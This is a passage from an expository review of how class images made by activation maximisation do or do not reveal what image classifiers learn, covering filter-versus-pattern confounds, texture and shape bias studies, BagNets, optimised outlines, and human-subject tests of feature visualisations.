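The problem was familiar to researchers who apply linear classifiers to brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a model's filter, the weights that extract the class from the measurements, from the pattern, which is how the measurements change with the class. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress the noise, and we can't tell from a single weight which of these it does. In one of their examples, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the class twice as much weight as the channel that has this information.

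For a linear classifier, calculating the covariance between each input and the classifier's output recovers the pattern. In the animal example, this gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows a difference in the coat and none in the ground. Activation maximisation with a squared penalty produces the filter instead of the pattern.

If the noise in each input is independent and equally strong, the filter and the pattern point in the same direction. Images are unlikely to meet this condition because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) tested the individual neurons of VGG16, a deep image classifier. They compared each neuron's weights with a direction estimated from the data, and the estimated direction captured more of the information in the neuron's input. They conclude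 that neurons in deep networks also use their weights largely to cancel irrelevant variation.

Nonlinear classifiers can have the same problem as a whole. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* gives an example with three inputs:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The class depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, and d is noise. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which cancels the noise and leaves s₁s₂. The derivative of this product with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is almost never zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) therefore warns that gradients assign importance to an input, x₃, that contains no information about the class.

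Still, the dark ground in the optimised image accurately reflects the classifier, since darkening the ground raises the score for class A, and is misleading only as a picture of the class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting, weather and objects in front of the target could play the same role in image classification. An unexpected background in a class image may therefore correct for such conditions rather than show what is typical of the class.

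### Adding the same function to every score

A class image made from the score can also contain features that have no effect on the classifier's answers. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this by adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every class score. The new probability of class c is

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_j exp(S_j + g) = e^g exp(S_c) / (e^g Σ_j exp(S_j)) = p_c

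Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every image x, because the factor e^g cancels. But it changes the gradient of the class score from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function of the image.

For example, suppose we add g(x) = −K‖x − t‖² to every class score, where t is a photograph of a teapot. The classifier gives the same answers, because all the scores for an image change by the same amount. But if K is large enough, maximising the score for "zebra", or any other class, produces a teapot.

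Maximising a probability avoids this problem. The gradient of its logarithm is

∇log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_j p_j ∇S_j

Adding ∇g to every score's gradient has no effect on the difference between the two terms, because the probabilities sum to one and ∇g cancels. But maximising the probability can also leave out features that the classes share, as it did with the four-pixel classifier. A dog without legs in such an image is therefore not evidence that the network has learned nothing about legs. Legs in an image made by maximising the score suggest that the network contains some information about them, but not that this information affects its answers.

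The gradient of a probability is not completely reliable either. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a small, high-frequency wave to the loss can change its gradient greatly while barely changing its value. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

Ordinary training does not add teapots to the scores, but the classification loss would not prevent it, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. The part of the scores that all classes share must therefore depend on other things, such as the network's architecture, its initial weights and any additional penalties.

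Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to find out how much the training method matters. One used score matching, which brings the gradient of each class score closer to the direction in which real images of that class become more probable. Another did the opposite, and a third penalised large gradients. They then made class images by gradient ascent from random starts and recorded how often a separately trained network recognised the intended class.

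| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Class images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The last two networks differ in accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the separate network recognised 80 per cent of the class images from one and 16 per cent from the other. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a network's class images. None of the images looked realistic, though. The changes in training also affected the probabilities, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shared function.

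### Reading the scores as a model of images

The freedom in the scores could also hold useful information about what images look like. Mordvintsev and colleagues argued that networks trained to discriminate contain "quite a bit of the information needed to generate images too". In their example, a network should learn that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, but that its size, colour and orientation do not matter. They based the argument on class images made with a simple prior. Direct Ascent Synthesis obtained whole scenes from CLIP, which is further evidence, although CLIP learned from captions rather than class labels.

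Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, put the idea into mathematical form. They treat the class scores as a model of images and classes together:

p(x, c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z

p(x) = Σ_c exp(S_c(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the total probability one. Nobody can calculate Z for a large network, so the density (the relative probability of an image) is unnormalised. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the usual softmax probability.

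In this model, the shared function affects an image's density. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same class probabilities as scores of 12, 11 and 10, but an image with the second set has a density e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high. Maximising a class score means looking for the image with the highest density for that class.

Any classifier's scores define a density over images, but ordinary training does nothing to make that density match real images. Srinivas and Fleuret found that their ordinarily trained network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. This is a serious objection to treating an ordinary classifier as a good model of images, though the classifier may still contain some information about what they look like.

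Grathwohl and colleagues trained the density as well as the class probabilities. Their program starts from random images and follows the gradient of the density, adding a little noise at each step, towards images with a high density. It then adjusts the weights to lower the density of these images and raise that of real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the network was 92.9 per cent accurate, against 95.8 per cent for an ordinary classifier of a similar design. Its images had an FID (lower is better) of 38.4, compared with 25.5 for a GAN of the time.

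The experiment shows that one network can classify well and generate recognisable images. However, it is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers, because the additional training taught the network about p(x), the distribution of images. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) reports that networks trained this way still produce worse images than dedicated generative models.

### Do more classes require more knowledge?

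A classifier can separate zebras from horses by their stripes alone, but not if it must also recognise tigers. Adding more varied classes generally makes more features useful. For example, legs help to separate dogs from snakes, which a classifier for all of ImageNet must do but a dog-breed classifier need not. Still, a classifier doesn't necessarily need many features. Ten perfectly reliable yes-or-no features can distinguish 1,024 classes, and none of them has to describe how an animal's parts fit together.

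Under stronger assumptions, learning to classify does require a network to learn everything that varies in the images. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that a set of hidden factors z, such as an object's size and position, determines each image, and that different factors always give different images. Each class has a typical set of factors v_c, and its members cluster around it:

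p(z|c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z)

The vectors z and v_c have length one, and a larger κ means a tighter cluster. For two equally common classes,

log[p(a|x) / p(b|x)] = κ(v_a − v_b)·z

A network can separate these two classes perfectly using only the component of z along v_a − v_b. Each additional class can add another direction, so covering five factors takes at least six classes. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, with enough classes spread widely enough, the best possible classifier's internal representation contains all the factors, up to a linear transformation.

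The dog-breed example is consistent with this. If every class has the same typical value for a factor, v_a − v_b is zero in that direction and the classifier does not need the factor. The assumption that the classes are widely spread rules out this case.

In simulations with 100 classes and five factors, a linear function of the network's representation explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the factors. The figure fell to 82.1 per cent with 20 factors, and to 65.5 per cent with five factors when the members of each class were very similar. Reizinger and colleagues also examined two ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They could predict most of the properties that people had labelled in the photographs, including shape, from the classifiers' representations better than chance. But a yes-or-no label for shape reveals little about how an object's parts are arranged, and a network may represent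 a property without using it to classify.

A proof about the best possible classifier may not apply to a trained one. In *Classification Diffusion Models*, Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024) studied a classifier that estimates how much noise an image contains. They proved that the gradient of the best such classifier gives the best possible denoiser, which is enough to generate images. But ordinary classification training gave poor results because the network's probabilities were accurate only for noise levels close to the correct one, so they also had to train the gradient directly. A classifier that only separates photographs from pure noise can become very accurate without learning much about photographs, and its weights then barely change.

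*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes the same problem with real classes. Once a few cues classify most of the training images correctly, those images contribute little to the gradient, so training does little to make the network learn anything else. The paper compares ordinary classifiers with diffusion models trained to model p(x|c). To classify a photograph, the diffusion model adds noise to it, predicts the noise once for each class, and returns the class whose prediction has the smallest error.

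On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, the diffusion model was 79.4 per cent accurate on the hardest group of images, compared with 32.2 per cent for the ordinary classifier. For blond hair in CelebA, the figures were 69.4 and 50.5 per cent, but sampling the classes equally often raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 68.9 per cent. The two kinds of model also had different architectures, so the training objective may not account for the whole difference.

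A network trained to classify can therefore learn what the objects in each class look like, but it does not have to. An object's form is more useful when the classes are varied, but wherever simpler cues separate the classes equally well, the network can reach the same accuracy without learning the form.

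## Do class images show whole objects or only textures, parts and backgrounds?

Most class images fall somewhere between a whole object and a plain texture. They usually contain recognisable parts, such as heads, eyes or patches of fur, but repeat them across the picture, mix several viewpoints and have little overall arrangement. Some of this disorder would appear whatever the classifier had learned, so the disorder alone does not show that the classifier learned the parts without learning how they fit together.

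### Why parts repeat

More evidence for a class raises its score, so an optimiser can raise the score further by adding a second head after the first. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a family of classifiers, called BagNets, in which this effect is easy to calculate. A BagNet scores each small patch of an image for every class, then averages each class's scores over the whole image, regardless of where the patches are.

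Suppose a model averages the evidence for "bicycle" over an image's 100 patches, where a wheel contributes 10, a frame 4, a saddle 3 and anything else 0. A normal bicycle then scores (10 + 10 + 4 + 3)/100 = 0.27, while five loose wheels score 0.50. Brendel and Bethge also use five wheels to explain how such a model differs from a person.

Parts can repeat even when a classifier responds to their arrangement. For example, an image might have room for five parts, where each wheel adds 2 to the score, a frame adds 1, and a frame correctly joined to two wheels adds a further 0.5. Five loose wheels score 10, while four wheels and a correctly joined frame score 9.5, so the highest-scoring image contains no bicycle. The bicycle would appear only if the correct arrangement added more than 1. Repeated wheels therefore suggest that the arrangement adds less to the score than replacing the frame with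 another wheel, though it may still add something.

Wrongly joined parts are better evidence that a classifier has not learned how parts fit together. If a class image shows a leg growing out of a dog's head, moving the leg to the body would take up no extra room, so a classifier that had learned the arrangement should score the corrected picture higher. The optimiser may still fail to find that picture, because it would have to erase the leg in one place and draw it in another. A simple test would be to edit the picture by hand and compare the two scores.

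Class images can mix viewpoints for a similar reason. A dog classifier has to recognise both a close-up of a face and a dog seen from the side, and the class score does not penalise an image that contains both. The linear classifier's two-headed horse was an extreme case.

A single optimised image can also make a unit look more specialised than it is. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit inside GoogLeNet whose optimised image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising several images together, with a penalty for similarity, produced some without eyes and one with upward curves. The unit responded mostly to fur, and even to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. A class image could mislead in the same way, since a clear head in the image does not mean that the classifier needs a head.

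### Dumbbells with arms attached

Class images can also include things that are not part of the object. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for "dumbbell", the pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The arms reveal a context cue that nobody had to suspect in advance. But Mordvintsev and colleagues offer their explanation only as a possibility, and do not report how many of the training photographs included arms. The picture also does not show that the network needs an arm to recognise a dumbbell. It might recognise one on a rack just as well, and an arm might only raise an already high score.

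Brendel and Bethge searched ImageNet's validation images for the patches that gave a BagNet the most evidence for each class. For "tench", a large fish, these patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers usually hold the fish up in the photographs. But the BagNets largely ignored the forest in a photograph of a deer.

### How far small patches can go

BagNets are surprisingly accurate for classifiers that cannot relate distant parts of an image. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet's five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's. A classifier can therefore score well on ImageNet without using information about how an animal's parts fit together.

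This does not establish that ordinary networks work the same way, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities. They used a texture-synthesis algorithm to scramble photographs while roughly preserving the local features VGG-16 responds to. People found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. In another test, they covered parts of an image separately and then together. If the separate effects add up to the combined effect, the network is treating the parts as independent evidence. For VGG-16, they nearly added up when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart.

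The results are weaker for newer networks. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts of the image. Brendel and Bethge could not repeat the scrambling test on ResNets because the scrambling algorithm does not work for them. VGG-16 seems to behave much like a BagNet, while a ResNet-50 may make somewhat more use of an object's overall form.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

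The best-known test of what classifiers use puts an object's shape in conflict with its texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, took 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures from 16 categories. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. The study's nine experiments involved 97 people in total.

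The measure, known as shape bias, is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 81% |

For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet training picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then no longer helped to identify the class, and the same kind of network learned to rely on shape. The figure for the ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore low because its training did not require it to rely on shape, not because of a limit in its architecture.

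### Does the texture bias hold up?

Several recent studies dispute how much the experiment shows about texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

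Burgert and colleagues reduced shape and texture information separately. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on the same 16 categories. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 pieces | Shuffled, 6 × 6 pieces | Texture smoothed |
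|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

They conclude that the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. However, the smoothing only weakened texture, and a similar filter left about half of it by their own measures. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

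For class images, the 3 × 3 column is the most interesting, because its pieces are about 75 pixels wide, large enough for a whole head. Shuffling them hardly affected recognition by most of the networks or by people, although people know where a dog's head belongs. Recognising a scrambled dog therefore does not show that a network has never learned the right arrangement.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the shape-bias formula. A network that identifies the shape in 8 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same shape bias as one that identifies them in 80 and 20 per cent. A network's shape bias can therefore rise simply because it has become worse at recognising textures.

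Kim and colleagues also found that many of the original pictures are hard to recognise. In a study with 88 people, agreement about the texture was 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They made new pictures that show either a shape or a texture, and agreement rose to 0.80 for textures and 0.98 for shapes. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified 46 per cent of the new shapes and 63 per cent of the new textures, compared with 4 and 21 per cent in the original pictures. By the old formula, that would raise the networks' average shape bias from 16 to 42 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the new shapes and textures come from different classes, which the researchers picked for being easy to recognise.

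The original figure of 22 per cent probably exaggerates how much a ResNet-50 relies on texture, but *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard image networks mostly classify by texture when it conflicts with shape. Networks also trained with language guidance relied more on shape.

### The same pieces, a different animal

"Shape" in these experiments can mean the curve of an ear or the layout of a whole body, but only the layout is relevant to whether a network has learned how parts fit together. To isolate layout, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used a diffusion model to generate pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

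The test has 72 pairs of pictures covering nine kinds of animal, and a network scores a point only if it identifies both pictures in a pair. A network that ignored arrangement would give the same answer to both and score nothing. Random guessing would get about one pair in 81 right.

| Network | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets, three patch sizes | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on class labels | 23.6% |
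| DINOv2, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and captions | 77.8% |

The ResNet-50 identified both animals in only 12 of the 72 pairs, but a network that ignored arrangement would have identified fewer. The vision transformer and SigLIP have similar ImageNet accuracy (76 and 75 per cent), so ordinary accuracy does not predict this ability.

Some of the gap may have other causes. The pictures are paintings, and a network trained only on ImageNet photographs may have trouble with the style. SigLIP's training also differed in ways other than its use of captions. Still, the ranking fits the earlier finding that the clearest whole scenes came from CLIP, which also learned from captions.

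Adversarial training and training on stylised images both raised the networks' shape bias but did little or nothing to improve their scores on the anagrams. So the clear, recognisable features in morphs made with robust classifiers do not imply that the network better represents how those features fit together.

### Is an outline enough?

One recent method removes texture from class images altogether. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, optimise a single closed outline, which they fill in and place on a black background. They describe the outline as a sum of rotating arrows:

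F(t) = Σ c_k e^{ikt}, with k from −K to K

As t runs from 0 to 2π, F(t) traces the outline once. The optimiser changes the numbers c_k. With K = 1 the outline is an ellipse, and each further pair of terms adds finer detail. A penalty keeps the ellipse dominant so that the outline does not become spiky.

For each pixel, the program calculates how many times the outline winds around it. This number is 1 inside a simple outline and 0 outside, and it sets the pixel's brightness. The program approximates it with a smooth formula so that backpropagation can compute the gradient of the class probability with respect to the c_k.

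ResNet-50's confidence in the class "ice bear" (ImageNet's name for the polar bear) rose from 1.14 per cent at K = 5 to 98.86 per cent at K = 25. Wang and colleagues then made outlines for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with seven networks. Once K exceeded 20, six of the networks assigned more than 96 per cent of the outlines to the intended class, and the seventh, a transformer, assigned about 90 per cent.

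A network that supposedly depends on texture can therefore classify an image with high confidence when the image has no texture. This does not show that the network recognises the shape of a bear. Every outline available at K = 5 is also available at K = 25, where the optimiser has 102 numbers to adjust instead of 22, so it should reach a higher confidence even if the added details look nothing like a bear.

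Wang and colleagues judge the outline for "tench" to be plainly a fish. They find the one for "golden retriever", which reached a confidence of 81.52 per cent, more abstract, though they see the contours of ears and paws in it. But they knew which class to look for, and they did not test whether people recognise the outlines.

There are two reasons to doubt that the outlines generally look like their classes. First, they work for almost every class, with a success rate above 96 per cent, or fewer than 40 failures. Yet ImageNet includes honeycombs and dishrags, which Kim and colleagues chose as examples of things people recognise by texture, and it is hard to say what the outline of a honeycomb would be. Second, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks were much worse than people at recognising the silhouettes of real objects. If optimised outlines succeed where real ones fail, they probably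 contain something that real ones lack, as adversarial examples do.

Two easy tests could check whether the network has learned the polar bear's shape. People could label each outline by choosing between "ice bear" and a few similar animals, and the network could classify the outlines of real polar bears, simplified to the same K. High scores on both would be good evidence that the network has learned the shape.

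Wang and colleagues also used their outlines as masks on photographs. A mask covering 26 per cent of a picture of a great white shark, including its teeth and dorsal fin, changed the classification to "hammerhead". They conclude that the network relies heavily on a few local features. But the optimiser also chose the shape of the mask, and the earlier experiment shows that a shape alone can determine the class. Covering the same features with a plain rectangle would be a useful comparison. The network still classified the picture as a shark, so the rest of the body also affected the result.

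### Yeast cells and brain tumours

Scientists have used class images to argue that a classifier has learned real biology. *Automated analysis of high‐content microscopy data with deep learning* (Kraus, Grys and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepLoc, a network trained to identify where in a yeast cell a protein is. In the microscope images, the protein glows green and the body of the cell glows red. The network learned from about 22,000 labelled cells to distinguish 15 locations, such as the nucleus and the bud neck.

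The class images keep the red channel of a real cell. Only the green channel was optimised, starting from noise. The image was blurred as it developed, and changes outside the cell were blocked. The cell's outline is therefore real, and only the green pattern inside it comes from the classifier.

Kraus and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and found them "convincing in their similarity to real compartment architecture". They report no test in which biologists named the location from the picture, and no measurements of the size or number of the green spots. Such checks seem worth doing, because the images for peroxisomes and for the spindle pole body both showed scattered dots. A yeast cell has many peroxisomes but only one or two spindle pole bodies, so the scattered dots are wrong for the spindle pole body. This may be the same repetition that fills a class image with wheels.

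They did check the network's predictions against known biology. Its average precision was 84 per cent against manually assigned locations for 2,833 proteins, compared with 70 per cent for an older method. They also exposed cells to a mating pheromone, and the 100 proteins that moved most, according to DeepLoc's predictions, included an unusually large share with known roles in mating. These are strong results for the classifier, but they don't depend on what its class images look like.

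Rustom, Moroze and colleagues (2024) provide much weaker evidence in *Deep learning and transfer learning for brain tumor detection and classification*. They trained AlexNet on brain scans to distinguish three types of tumour from each other and from normal brains, then optimised an image for each class. Astrocytomas gave a repeating pattern of nodes, and oligodendrogliomas gave more bulbous shapes. Oligoastrocytoma is a mixture of the other two types, and its image seemed to combine nodes and bulbs. The images for normal brains had no clear shapes.

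Rustom and colleagues call these patterns "feature prints" of the tumours, but they judged them only by eye. They neither asked radiologists to match the patterns to tumour types nor compared the patterns with measurements of real tumours. One of their results shows that a plausible pattern can be misleading. A network trained on one kind of scan correctly identified only 12.5 per cent of the oligoastrocytomas in its test set, yet its class image for that tumour appeared to have the expected mixture of nodes and bulbs.

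The networks may also have learned a shortcut. All the normal scans came from one hospital in Boston, while most of the tumour scans came from public collections. Rustom and colleagues acknowledge that slight differences in scan format may have influenced the classifications. This could help explain why the networks were almost perfect at recognising normal brains but had more trouble telling the tumours apart. We can't tell from the class images whether this happened, because the "normal" image would be expected to look blank either way.

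### Tests that would separate form from cues

No study described here has directly tested whether class images show what a classifier has learned about form, although most of the tools exist. A simple first test would be to cut a class image into its parts, rearrange them and compare the class scores. Adding thin grey lines between the parts in every version, including the original, would ensure that the cuts themselves did not cause any difference in score. A BagNet could serve as a baseline, because any drop in its score must come from damage to local features.

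Researchers could also test whether activation maximisation can show how parts are arranged when the classifier has certainly learned this. They could train a network on two classes made from the same parts, such as faces with the eyes above the mouth and faces with the eyes below it. Only the arrangement separates these classes, so an accurate network must have learned it. If the class images were still a jumble of eyes and mouths, the optimisation would be at fault, and jumbled images from other classifiers would be weak evidence of what those classifiers had learned. The earlier experiment with cut-up bramblings was similar, but it used an image generator that could produce whole birds by itself.

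Planted shortcuts would show how often class images reveal a cue that the classifier uses. Accuracy alone cannot show what a classifier relies on. *Probing the Probes* trained simple classifiers to detect 148 concepts, such as "horse", from a network's activations. It then trained a second set with no examples of the concept, using images that the first set had mistaken for it. The second set still averaged 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the first.

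Researchers could test how often class images reveal the cues a network uses by adding a small symbol to most of the training photographs of one class and training a second network without it. People who did not know which network was which would then look for the symbol in the class images. Repeating this with symbols, backgrounds and faint patterns would give a detection rate for each kind of cue. Tests of visual counterfactuals that use planted shortcuts already work in much this way. Without such a rate, a class image with no suspicious background is weak evidence that the network does not rely on one, especially as a blue sky was apparently enough to spoil the morphs from zebras to horses.

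Class images can omit features that all the classes share, because these features can cancel out of the classification. Testing whether a network has learned them therefore requires a different method. Suppose one network is trained on artificial animals that all have four legs, and another on animals whose number of legs depends on the class. If only the second network's class images showed legs, their absence from the first network's images would reflect the task and not necessarily what that network had learned about legs. Researchers could then show the first network animals with three, four and five legs and check whether its internal activations distinguish them. The activations might well do so even though the network's class images have no legs.

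## Do these images explain how the classifier treats real photographs?

Researchers have tested whether synthetic images explain a network's behaviour by showing people the images for a unit and asking them to predict how it responds to new photographs. Most of these tests use hidden units, whose meaning isn't known in advance. Class images come from output units with known labels, so the results apply to them only indirectly.

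### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could tell which photographs activate a feature map in GoogLeNet, where each map is produced by a single filter. In each trial, a participant saw one photograph that activated the map very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one with the stronger activation. Reference images on either side showed examples of strong and weak activation. These were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*.

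In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 72 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 91 per cent with photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Units that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, so a biased choice of published examples does not seem to be the main problem.

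Participants may have reached some of the correct answers by elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn, for example, a participant can rule out a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. People were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent of the time for a vision transformer.

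But elimination cannot explain the whole result. When Borowski and colleagues gave people one strongly activating reference image and no weakly activating ones, they answered correctly about 64 per cent of the time with a synthetic image and 73 per cent with a photograph.

Photographs have an advantage as references here because they look like the test photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to predict responses to natural images. That is fair, but a person can match two pictures of dogs without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole face.

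### Covering part of a photograph

*Feature Visualization* claims that optimisation can separate what activates a unit from what only appears alongside it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs cannot show whether the eyes or the face activates a unit, but a synthetic image can contain eyes alone. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim on GoogLeNet in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

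The study involved 323 people online, and the main comparison used 50 people for each type of reference image. The table also includes two simple rules that don't depend on the unit.

| Guidance | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone, partly blurred or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy with the main object visible | 63% |
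| Rule: choose the copy whose square hides less contrast | 63% |

Synthetic images therefore helped people slightly more than having no images, but no more than photographs did. Inattention probably does not explain this, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. However, a fixed square is an imprecise way to hide part of an image. It may cover an eye and half the face together, in which case knowing that the unit responds to eyes helps little.

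Newer synthetic images have done better in tests of this kind. Fel and colleagues found a clear benefit from MACO images, and participants in VITAL's second user study made no mistakes on class units. But class units may be easy even without synthetic images, because a photograph with a high zebra score usually contains a zebra, and people can guess that covering the zebra will lower the score. A test of class images therefore needs a control group that doesn't see them, which Fel and colleagues included.

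### Newer networks are no easier to understand

Using larger networks or more training images does not seem to help. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with two photographs on nine networks, which had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. At least 63 people completed trials for each network, and the study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

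With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs throughout. They worked significantly better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, as expected if robust gradients add more recognisable features. Some of the other differences may come from the optimisation method, which researchers had developed mostly on GoogLeNet.

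The easy version of the task also makes the images seem more useful than they are. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Only one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more strongly than that, yet accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance. So the images mostly helped people recognise extreme cases. A classifier must also classify ordinary photographs, in which the evidence for a class is often much weaker.

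Colin and colleagues removed the second photograph so that participants could not answer by elimination. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to appear, or described the feature in words. The features came from six vision transformers and were extracted using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active.

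The analysis covered 377 people. On a scale where chance is 50, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on class labels and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of similar size. CLIP, whose synthetic scenes were the clearest, scored highest of the four, at 79.7. The models' accuracy on standard tasks did not predict their scores, but with six models the study could have detected only a strong relationship.

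People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for clicks. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature. We cannot tell from the study how much the synthetic images contributed, because participants always saw them together with photographs and maps.

### Do class images activate the same units as photographs?

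A different test uses class units and needs no participants. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, reason that a good class image of a cat should activate many of the units that photographs of cats activate. They checked this in GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1:

1. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten class images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They also collected photographs, leaving out any that the network misclassified.
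2. They ran all the images through the network and recorded the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, they compared pairs of images by rank correlation, which is high if the same activations tend to be large in both. The pairs were two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, or a class image and a photograph of its class.
4. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the average for photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes.

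Suppose the average correlations in one layer are 0.40 for photographs of the same class, 0.30 for photographs of different classes and 0.32 for class images and their photographs. The class images then score (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.40 − 0.30) = 0.2.

For roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the real scores were close to 0, meaning that a class image of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of pizza do. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that class images take a largely different path through the network and therefore do not explain how it processes photographs.

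Geirhos and colleagues accept that synthesised images may differ harmlessly from photographs in the early layers, which respond to low-level features such as edges, colours and textures. A drawing of a cat would differ from photographs there too. But they point out that the mismatch continues into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

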